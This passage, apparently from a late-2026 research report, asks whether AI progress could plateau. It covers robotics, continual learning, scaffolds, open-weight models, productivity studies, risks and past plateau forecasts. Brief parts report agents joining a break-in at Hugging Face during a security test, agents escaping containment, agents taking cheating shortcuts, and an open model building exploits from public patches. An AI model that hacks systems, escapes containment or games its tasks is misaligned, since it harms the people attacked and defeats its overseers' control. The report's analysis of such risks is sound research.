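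Playground has followed five of the benchmarks since January 2025 and counts a task as reliable if the best system succeeds in at least four attempts out of five. Over a year, the reliable share of tasks grew from 17% to 25%, and it then reached 43% in only three more months. The best system's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in the same three months, after no measurable progress the year before. However, robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Playground calculates that at the recent pace, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, but three months is a short period on which to base that forecast.

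Anthropic has also tested language models on simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. Hinchcliffe reports scores of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Success rates on real hardware are likely to be lower, because the simulation leaves out complications such as a greasy cup handle.

How much a failure matters depends on the workplace. Suppose a factory robot packs each part correctly 96% of the time. It would have about a 50% chance of packing 17 parts in a row without a failure, and it would fail about 40 times in a thousand parts. A person can deal with those 40 failures. The factory can also arrange bins and lighting to suit the robot, but a plumbing company that used robots couldn't rearrange every customer's kitchen.

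Language models have succeeded at controlling robots, which weakens LeCun's case that systems trained mainly on text can't handle the physical world, though these models also learn from images. Their success doesn't show how soon such robots will work in unfamiliar places, where hardware, speed and safety matter as much as the model.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means acquiring and keeping knowledge and skills during use. People do it without trying. A new bookkeeper is slow in the first week, but after six months knows which supplier always sends invoices late and what the finance director means by "soon".

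A language model can learn a lot within one session, because everything in its context (the text it can currently read) affects what it writes next. But its weights don't change, so each new session starts with the same model the developer released, and whatever it worked out earlier is lost unless the scaffold saved it.

The usual remedy is to have the agent keep notes, which work well for anything it can put into words, such as a supplier's habits, the steps of a procedure or a mistake to avoid. Frieder's system kept such notes on unfamiliar games. Preserving more of a model's own reasoning helps further.

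With a longer context, an agent can keep the full record instead of choosing what to write down, but this costs more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so rereading a million-token history before each of 100 actions would cost $800. Developers can cut this cost sharply by storing and reusing the model's earlier processing. The loss of accuracy that Sinha and colleagues found in long records, even those without errors, is harder to fix.

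Notes and long contexts don't replace skills that are hard to describe. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model made a chart cluttered with far too much information, while a staff designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Even with all the examples available, the model didn't pick up the taste behind them. In general, the models did worst at learning patterns from examples and at tasks that called for judgment.

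Changing the weights might teach such things, but new training tends to damage what a model already knows, because the same weights serve many purposes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on older general knowledge. Ordinary training cut its score by 89%. When they changed only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%.

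Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. A model usually performs better with a worked example in its context. They used the model with the example as a teacher and trained the same model, without the example, to match the teacher on the student's own attempts. This moved what the model learned from the example from the context into the weights. Because the teacher and student were so similar, the training changed little else, and one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

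Learning a handful of skills in an experiment falls far short of learning a job over six months in an office. A company that sells one model to millions of customers would also have to store separate changes for each of them, keep each customer's secrets from the others, and make sure that a model that had passed its safety tests still behaved well after weeks of further learning. For now, developers use a cruder substitute and release a better model every few months. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 came out between June and November 2026. Each new version has more general knowledge of accounting, but it has no information about this company's late supplier until someone gives it the notes.

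### Better models or better engineering

Some of these gaps can be narrowed by improving the systems around the model. Letting models keep notes and their earlier reasoning raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 with no change to the models themselves, so much of what looks like poor memory is an engineering problem. Agents can connect directly to databases instead of clicking through interfaces. Backups let people undo an agent's mistakes, approval steps can catch mistakes before they do harm, and tests written by people expose errors that the agent would otherwise miss. Companies can do all of this with existing models, one workplace at a time.

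Other failures persist even in good setups. Epoch AI's models had instructions and examples, but still misread a faulty experiment and failed to grasp what mattered about a style. Adding a second agent to criticise the first helps only with errors the critic can detect, and the automated judge detected too few. Agents probably need better models to judge their own work and to control unfamiliar objects precisely. To learn a tacit skill over months, they may also need a new training method, since notes can't capture such skills.

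Improving either the model or the system around it can reduce cheating and make agents more reliable. Monitoring can catch some shortcuts, and better-designed training rewards could make models less likely to take them. For long tasks, a lower error rate and a higher repair rate are interchangeable in the formula, so either a better model or a better checker will improve reliability. Where no good checker exists, only a better model can improve the result.

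Of the six abilities, using ordinary software and pursuing day-long goals look the most likely to become dependable by the end of 2028, given how fast the scores are rising. Learning on the job over months and doing physical work in unfamiliar places are much less certain. Agents could remain poor at both while the ECI kept rising, because the ECI hardly measures either.

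## What a plateau would and would not prevent

Suppose nobody ever builds a model more capable than Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the best that companies had released by December 2026. This assumption is stricter than the plateau defined earlier, which allows slow improvement and may end after a year. People could still improve the software around these models, fine-tune models for particular jobs, run them for longer, and train cheaper ones that match them.

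### The same models in better systems

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such methods had added up to then. They asked how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. If an enhanced model trained with compute C performs as well as an ordinary model trained with C′, then

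compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the improvement was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Telling a model to think step by step was equivalent to more than a ninefold increase on many tests, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

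Under Ho and colleagues' estimate of how compute affects ECI scores, a fivefold gain equals about 6 points and a 20-fold gain about 12, or five to ten months of progress at the recent rate. These figures overstate the effect, because each technique helped only with certain tasks. Since 2023, developers have also built the best of these techniques into their models, which now learn to reason and use tools during training, so developers cannot add those gains again.

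In a more recent study, *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds using results from 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. In the strongest cases, a different scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of algorithmic progress. However, they mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, so some of the saving may reflect a weak baseline or specialised scaffolds that fit their benchmarks too closely.

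The effect on success rates is less consistent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but success rates by no more than 8 percentage points. In February 2026, METR compared the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex with its own simple ones and found no significant difference in the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that changing the scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points on a test of general assistant tasks.

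The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from scaffolding on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Programming results collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) fit the prediction better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The difference between the two findings may reflect how well existing scaffolds suit each kind of task. Developers have worked on programming agents for years, while less familiar settings still offer easy gains. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a small change to an agent's instructions raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 in all four configurations tested, though the agent used more tokens.

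Better scaffolds would therefore make today's models much cheaper to use and sometimes more successful. In an extreme case, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 70.3% to 100% with an adapted setup. Scores on some agent benchmarks would keep rising after the models had stopped improving, which could hide the plateau for a while. Gundlach and colleagues have no data on how much further scaffolds could improve. If engineers soon converge on the best designs, most of the gains would come in the first year or two.

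Specialisation could bring further improvement in particular trades. A company can fine-tune a model on its own records, or give it tools so that it doesn't have to improvise. Raffel cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable to fix a small bug in a user interface. The model built an elaborate system for running the program and taking screenshots before changing two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

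### Longer runs at lower prices

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' time horizon on narrow hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The gain required no new model, so users of a frozen model could get it too, wherever they had been using low token limits.

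Long tasks are expensive, though. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in line with the time it takes a skilled person. A task that takes a person an hour uses millions of tokens, and one that takes a week uses billions. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a billion tokens cost $8,000, twice what an engineer charging $100 an hour earns in a week. A tenfold fall in price would bring the cost to $800. Some week-long tasks that are possible but too expensive today would then become routine, without any improvement in the model.

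Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual token budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found diminishing returns from extra tokens in models from every period studied, and better-trained models were ahead at any given budget. On a set of hard science questions, models needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,000. Longer runs can therefore replace some training, but only up to a limit and with many more tokens.

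Prices would probably keep falling for some time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used index has fallen at a median rate of 73-fold a year, though the estimate depends heavily on which scores are included. Much of the fall comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones. Developers could keep shrinking models after the best ones stopped improving, but not forever. Ruiloba Portilla cites evidence that below a certain size, a model can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. Raffel suspects that a model can be big enough and still be much smaller than today's largest. Better chips would lower costs further.

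### Models that anyone can download

If the best closed models stopped improving, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up with them. Estimates of the gap range from about three months to ten. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily train for.

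These estimates imply that open-weight developers would match today's best models between March and October 2027 if they kept up their pace, though matching them on the most demanding work might take longer. The developers could train on answers from the closed models, but they would also need money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term progress of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and predicts that their use will spread as businesses automate repetitive tasks.

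Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw them or raise the price. The hardware needed to run open models of a given ability also tends to get cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less. At that rate, people could run models close to today's best at home by the end of 2027. Many users would be people who can't afford the best models now or aren't allowed to send their data to another company.

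### Writing code and shipping it

Most organisations do not yet use the abilities that models already have. Software companies adopted AI early, but two studies from 2026 show how far even their output lags behind what the tools can do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output, measured as monthly pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer, rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but took ten months to double. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

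AI can't be credited with the whole increase in developers' output, because other things changed at the company too. The study compared developers with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month, and attributes a 1.46-fold increase to the tools. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, then rose further with accumulated use. After each of three major model releases, it rose no more for AI users than for others. This suggests that people could go on getting more out of a fixed set of models, but the evidence is weak because few developers were still working without AI by then, and a new model might have helped everyone at once.

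Review became harder to keep up with because the company's total number of changes roughly tripled, while it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, with automated review covering the difference. The number of changes later reversed is a crude measure of quality, because problems with the design of the code could take years to appear. Most firms would probably gain less, since this company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on spending.

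*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how three generations of AI tools affected the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Together, they raised the number of saved code changes by 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50% and releases of finished software by 30%. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't release software directly (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

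Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here only for illustration, that corresponds to

output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

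If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because human effort would stay the same.

The number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the new apps were poor, or good ones take time to find an audience. Better models might ease some of these bottlenecks, and Demirer and colleagues find that the effects follow the timing of major model launches. But companies can also ease bottlenecks without better models, for example by forming smaller teams and moving people from writing code to testing and releasing it.

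### A technology that spreads over decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Invention can be fast, but companies then have to develop useful products, and workers and institutions have to change their habits. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work. Likewise, investment in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only alongside new skills and reorganised work.

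One reply is that people have taken up AI much faster than earlier technologies. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. Another reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. A sufficiently capable agent could read a company's manuals, connect its old databases and learn its habits, so the company would hardly have to reorganise.

If models stopped improving now, the second reply would be much weaker. Today's agents can write the software that connects two databases, but they can't learn a job over months as a new employee does. Companies would have to adapt to the models, which is slow. Most of the change might take a few years in software, where tests are common and workers already use the tools, but it could easily take a decade or more in medicine, law and government.

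AI would still bring large changes after a plateau. Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* describes a possible future in which models get cheaper and faster but no longer improve exponentially. Products built on them would be "a Big Deal" without changing the future of humanity. Institutions could also plan more calmly. EDUCAUSE Review recommends that universities teach people to use AI well instead of redesigning the whole curriculum.

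### Agents that could and could not be built

Companies could build many useful agents from today's models, mainly for work where mistakes are easy to detect and undo. An agent can translate an old program into a new programming language if the original tests still apply. It can match invoices to payments and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Fable 5.2 satisfies clients on about 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and an agency could learn which kinds of projects those are and offer only those.

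Such agents could work for a long time on one well-defined project. AISI describes a test by Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens and did work that would have taken an engineer weeks. The agent can check each part against the original program, so it can find and fix its own mistakes.

An agent that replaces an employee is much less likely. In the simulated office test described earlier, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of its working days. If better scaffolds halved its failures, it would complete 84.8%. Assuming each day is independent, it would then complete all five days of a working week 44% of the time, and 20 working days in a row less than 4% of the time. Someone would still have to supervise it, and the savings would depend on how many agents one person could supervise.

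A plateau would also delay agents for work that requires learning tacit skills, judging quality without a clear standard, or repairing pipes in unfamiliar houses. Researchers could keep working on ways for models to learn after release. If one worked well enough for an agent to master a job over six months, that agent would be more capable than today's models, and the plateau would be over.

### Risks with and without better models

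Criminals don't need better models to cause more harm than they do now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 that used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When developers of the web browser Firefox fix a security flaw, the repaired code becomes public before users receive the update. The model used such fixes to produce working attacks on six unrepaired releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Raffel mentions a worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer) that reportedly runs on a mediocre local model inside a sophisticated harness.

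These attacks would get cheaper and more capable during a plateau. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. On that estimate, anyone could download a model with today's best hacking abilities by about the middle of 2027, without the filters and monitoring that companies apply to their own services. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks and found that performance rose steadily with inference compute, without leveling off. Falling prices would therefore let attackers attempt longer and more complicated operations with the same model.

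But defenders would eventually benefit from the freeze. A fixed model run at a given budget can find only a limited number of flaws in a program, and the program's developers can run the same model before release and fix what it finds. When models improve every few months, each new one may uncover flaws that the last one missed, so the work is never finished. A plateau would let careful organisations catch up, though those with old equipment that nobody updates would stay exposed.

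A model's risks can also grow after its developer has finished testing it. Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", in which protective measures apply before a model reaches a level of ability considered dangerous, to leave room for later gains from tools and scaffolds. This would remain important in a plateau, because a larger token budget alone can make a model's time horizon seven times as long.

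A plateau would reduce the dangers that depend on much greater ability. An AI that outwits every attempt to control it, or improves itself faster than people can follow, would probably need skills that today's agents lack, such as sound judgment over months of independent work. These dangers can't be cleanly separated from the risks of existing models, which already surpass nearly everyone in mathematics and are very strong at hacking. But researchers could at least study a fixed set of abilities without having to guess what the next model will add.

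### Investors, regulators and rival designs

The leading companies can charge high prices because their models are better than those anyone can download. A model loses that advantage quickly when its developer stops improving it. GPT-4o scored 95.5 on a composite of four benchmarks compiled by SemiAnalysis. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3 reached 94.1 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that an open model scored within two points of Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price. If open models caught up in 2027, competition would push prices towards the cost of running a model.

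The companies would save money on training, which cost OpenAI roughly $10 billion according to leaked documents cited by Raffel. Some might become more profitable for a while. They might also keep some of their advantage by training models and scaffolds together, which Gundlach and colleagues think outsiders would struggle to copy. But investors have financed data centres because they expected much better models, and share prices had already fallen in late 2026. Investment in chips for training would probably drop sharply. Investment in chips for serving customers would hold up better, as long as use grew faster than the cost of each task fell.

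A plateau would give safety researchers and lawmakers more time. New models now come out every few months, so a careful study of one can be out of date before it is published. If progress stalled, researchers could examine the same models for years, and a law could take effect while the systems it described were still the best available. But nobody would recognise the plateau at first, so companies would keep racing for perhaps a year, taking each disappointing model for a temporary setback. After that, governments might lose interest just as the extra time became useful.

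A plateau would also make it easier for a different architecture to succeed. Suppose a new design starts 20 ECI points behind the best transformers and improves by 10 points a year. It would never catch up if transformers kept improving by 14 points a year, but it would catch up in two years if they stopped improving. Investors would have more reason to back such a design, though they might have less money to spend on it.

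If a new method appeared, progress could resume with a jump. If OpenAI kept building at its planned pace for two more years, it would have about six times the compute, worth about 7 ECI points by Ho and colleagues' estimate, not counting any benefit from the method itself. A fall in investment during the plateau would shrink the jump but probably not remove it, because the existing data centres would remain.

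### Now or in two years

The effects would be very different if models improved for two more years before levelling off. At 14 points a year, the best ECI score would rise by 28 points by December 2028. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold, from a working week to roughly two working years. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach about eleven weeks. Horizons that long may be impossible to measure, but either would let an agent take on whole projects that a person now has to break up.

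Less of the economy would then depend on people to catch mistakes. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's odds of satisfying a client rose nearly fourfold in the four months to November 2026. If they rose only tenfold over the next two years, agents would satisfy clients on about 88% of projects. Companies in some fields would still adopt agents slowly, but a manager could hand over most work of this kind without first knowing which tasks agents do well.

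The risks would also stay at a higher level than if progress stopped now. Open-weight models would catch up with the best models of December 2028 in the following months, and attackers could use them to do whatever those models could do. Regulators would get the same extra time, but they would spend it controlling abilities that were already widely available. With a plateau now, they could prepare for many of those abilities before anyone had built them.

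A later plateau might also be shorter. If progress stopped now, people would have to lead the search for a new architecture, because today's models are weak at choosing what to research. After two more years of progress, models might be able to lead the search themselves, with thousands of copies testing ideas at once.

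## How plateau predictions have fared and what forecasters expect now

Long before large language models existed, people predicted that neural networks would level off. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks, called perceptrons, could not learn certain basic patterns, and they doubted that more complex ones would do much better. Enthusiasm and funding fell for over a decade. Their proofs were correct, but they were wrong to doubt more complex networks. Several predictions since 2022 have also been right about a weakness but wrong about its consequences.

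### The wall of 2022

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits, "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

Marcus argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that the laws are only observations and could stop holding. He cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but not more trustworthy, and in which scaling faltered on reasoning and common sense. In another of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about a thirsty person who added a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, and it continued that the person drank it and died. Marcus recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods,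 which apply explicit rules as ordinary software does. In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entry 3 to 1.

The essay is hard to score because it set no deadline and hedged with "may" and "perhaps". But as a forecast that progress would level off, it was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, the best ECI score has since risen by about 48 points, and models have improved most at reasoning.

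Marcus was partly right in 2022 that scaling would not be enough. In an essay after reasoning models appeared, he conceded that longer reasoning was working "to some degree", but counted the need for it as support for his view. That is fair, since OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came almost entirely from methods other than larger pretraining runs. Those methods were not the hybrid systems he had in mind, though today's agents do rely on symbolic tools such as programming languages and proof checkers.

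In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he also described the essay differently, saying it was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That claim is unresolved, and would still be even if models improved every year until 2035.

### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the largest new training runs had disappointed the companies running them. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Marcus wrote in Fortune (2025) that he had always known scaling could not last forever.

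The reports were right about pretraining at OpenAI. Orion became GPT-4.5, and the pretraining loss of the company's main models stayed nearly flat until the end of 2025.

Overall progress continued because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning more than made up for stalled pretraining. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning models two months before the reports appeared. Pretraining recovered in 2026, so the reports were right about it for about a year, but anyone who took them as a forecast for AI as a whole was wrong.

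Sutskever had not made that forecast. He also told Reuters that scaling the right thing mattered more than ever, which implies he expected progress to continue by another method.

### The reaction to GPT-5

Many users found GPT-5 underwhelming when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and some asked for the older GPT-4o back. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue and overhyped. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than this.

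The name GPT-5 led the critics to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 scored about 24 points more than GPT-4, but OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, so people who had used those models saw only the last 3 points of that gain. GPT-5 also had a real weakness, since it came during the flat years of OpenAI's pretraining.

The best ECI score kept rising at about its usual rate for ten months after the disappointment, and then rose faster, so the prediction of a plateau was wrong within its first year.

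### *A Bear Case*

In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025 shortly after GPT-4.5 came out, Thane Ruthenis predicted that progress would continue in name but matter less and less. GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and the pattern would continue through GPT-6, with "meaningless benchmark jumps" and nothing paradigm-shifting. Ruthenis also expected that reinforcement learning would not generalise far beyond tasks that are easy to check.

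Ruthenis's forecast about model generations has failed on the available measures. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the ECI, 19 points above GPT-5, and the mathematical results of 2026 are hard to dismiss as meaningless. But Ruthenis had in mind models improved mainly by enormous increases in pretraining, and OpenAI did not build such models, so part of the forecast was never tested.

Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025. This was too optimistic, because AI did not beat the hardest tier until September 2026. Ruthenis was too pessimistic about mathematics as a whole, expecting that longer reasoning would not lead to "math being solved". AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has settled several of the field's most famous problems.

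The forecast about tasks that are hard to check is partly right. Models still do poorly at designing evaluations and at Epoch AI's office work, though their scores on freelance projects, which people judge, have risen quickly. The prediction that language models will not become general, autonomous agents extends into the 2030s and is still unresolved. Unlike many sceptics, Ruthenis said in advance which event would undermine the argument.

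### Lunt's list for the end of 2027

Lunt predicted a plateau more directly in 2025, in a list that was part of a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lunt calls the list a guess based on intuition, and the period it covers ends in thirteen months. The table shows the items with enough evidence to judge.

| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | Position in December 2026 | Verdict so far |
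|---|---|---|
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | The best ECI scores are above their earlier trend | Wrong so far |
| No important scientific breakthroughs by AI, except by accident | Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP | Wrong |
| No great business ideas or novel, funny jokes | No success comparable to mathematics | Holding |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face | Wrong |
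| AI does not meaningfully improve itself | METR tentatively credits AI with most of Anthropic's speed-up | Doubtful |
| AI does not fully automate AI research | People still choose the problems and check the results | Holding |
| AI does not outperform most programmers or AI researchers | Strong on week-long software tasks, weak at directing research | Open |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Code changes up 180%, releases up 30% | Partly right |
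| AI stays on task much longer and beats many unfamiliar video games | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup | Largely right |
| Models still reason in written text | The leading reasoning models do | Holding |
| No government body with the power to slow AI discusses doing so | The US government forced two models off the market in June | Wrong in substance |
| No useful humanoid robots beyond demonstrations | Robots are slow and fail at most real tasks | Holding |

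The science prediction failed most clearly. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds physics to the list of November's results, including a candidate framework for quantising gravity. Physicists will need time to judge the framework, since a proof checker can't test whether a theory describes nature. The article also notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, but a proof that a mathematician and a model worked on for months did not come about "by accident".

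Few people expected the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, even just before it became public. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the evening before asked whether an AI would need several more years to find a proof. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seems to qualify as "scary", though that is a matter of judgment. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack during a security test in July 2026. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) lists agents that escape containment and conspire to hack websites among the warning signs that even sceptical computer scientists would have accepted twenty years ago.

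Simply counting correct predictions would make Lunt's record look better than it is. Several of the predictions only deny the most extreme events in *AI 2027*, and full automation of research could fail to arrive by the end of 2027 even if AI keeps improving. The predictions doing worst are those that depend on Lunt's own theory that language models will stall because they can't make new connections. Those that are holding up mostly concern how far AI has replaced people.

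The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons in February 2026 also failed as a prediction, because a model had passed the curve's ceiling before the paper came out.

### How the optimists did

Optimistic forecasts have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus pointed out in the Nautilus essay that by 2022 deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic does. Both men foresaw what the technology would learn to do better than they foresaw how soon people would rely on it.

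*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gave dates and numbers. The scenario came out in April 2025, and *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from that October, found progress only about a month behind it. In February 2026, a fuller assessment by the AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Later that year, the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

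These percentages imply a fairly short delay. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, until about March 2028. At 90%, it would happen in mid-2027. The authors graded their own predictions, and their average combines test scores with company valuations and data-centre construction, so it does not measure capability alone. Revenue at the leading companies has been higher than in the scenario, but there is no sign that China has merged its main AI projects, which the scenario placed by mid-2026.

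A forecast can therefore be too optimistic and still be far more accurate than a forecast of a plateau, because progress at 65% of the pace of an extremely fast scenario is still fast.

### Whether forecasters usually guess too low

Many papers begin by saying that AI has progressed quickly, but Epoch AI observes that few say how quickly or whether anyone expected it. Forecasting tournaments can show whether anyone expected the progress, because participants record numerical predictions in advance.

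The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Its 2025 paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts with what happened. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI achieved by mid-2025.

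| Result by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off. Forecasters in an earlier contest, organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, also underestimated progress on MATH. In 2021 they expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, and it was 50%. But they overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to manipulation.

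The four results in the table are not independent either. All of them improved because companies began spending far more on language models after 2022, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four. They could now make the opposite mistake if they extrapolate from those years and investment falls.

Year-ahead forecasts by people close to the field have a more mixed record. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions are deliberately bold and cover politics and business as well as technology, so the misses are not evidence of a bias towards optimism or pessimism.

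### The Stanford panel

On 10 November 2026 Stanford University's AI100 study published its latest five-yearly report, by a panel of 12 experts led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. According to Constantin, the panel thinks that developers who rely on scaling are short of good new data and that the computing power behind the leading models has become too expensive. It expects them to turn to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning instead.

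The panel does not forecast a plateau, although headlines reported that scaling was reaching its limits. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve conclusions, the last of which is that progress since 2021 has been unprecedented and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace holds. The panel describes a change in inputs, as the reports of November 2024 did.

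The report's diagnosis fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026. OpenAI published its record of falling pretraining loss about two weeks after the report appeared, so the panel could not have considered it. The panel warned that readers would find the report out of date.

Stanford's other large survey of the field, the AI Index, concludes that capability is "accelerating, not plateauing", as quoted by OODA Loop. For example, the best score on one programming benchmark rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. This doesn't contradict AI100's warning, which is about what goes into building models, because the AI Index measures how well they perform.

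### What the sceptics now say

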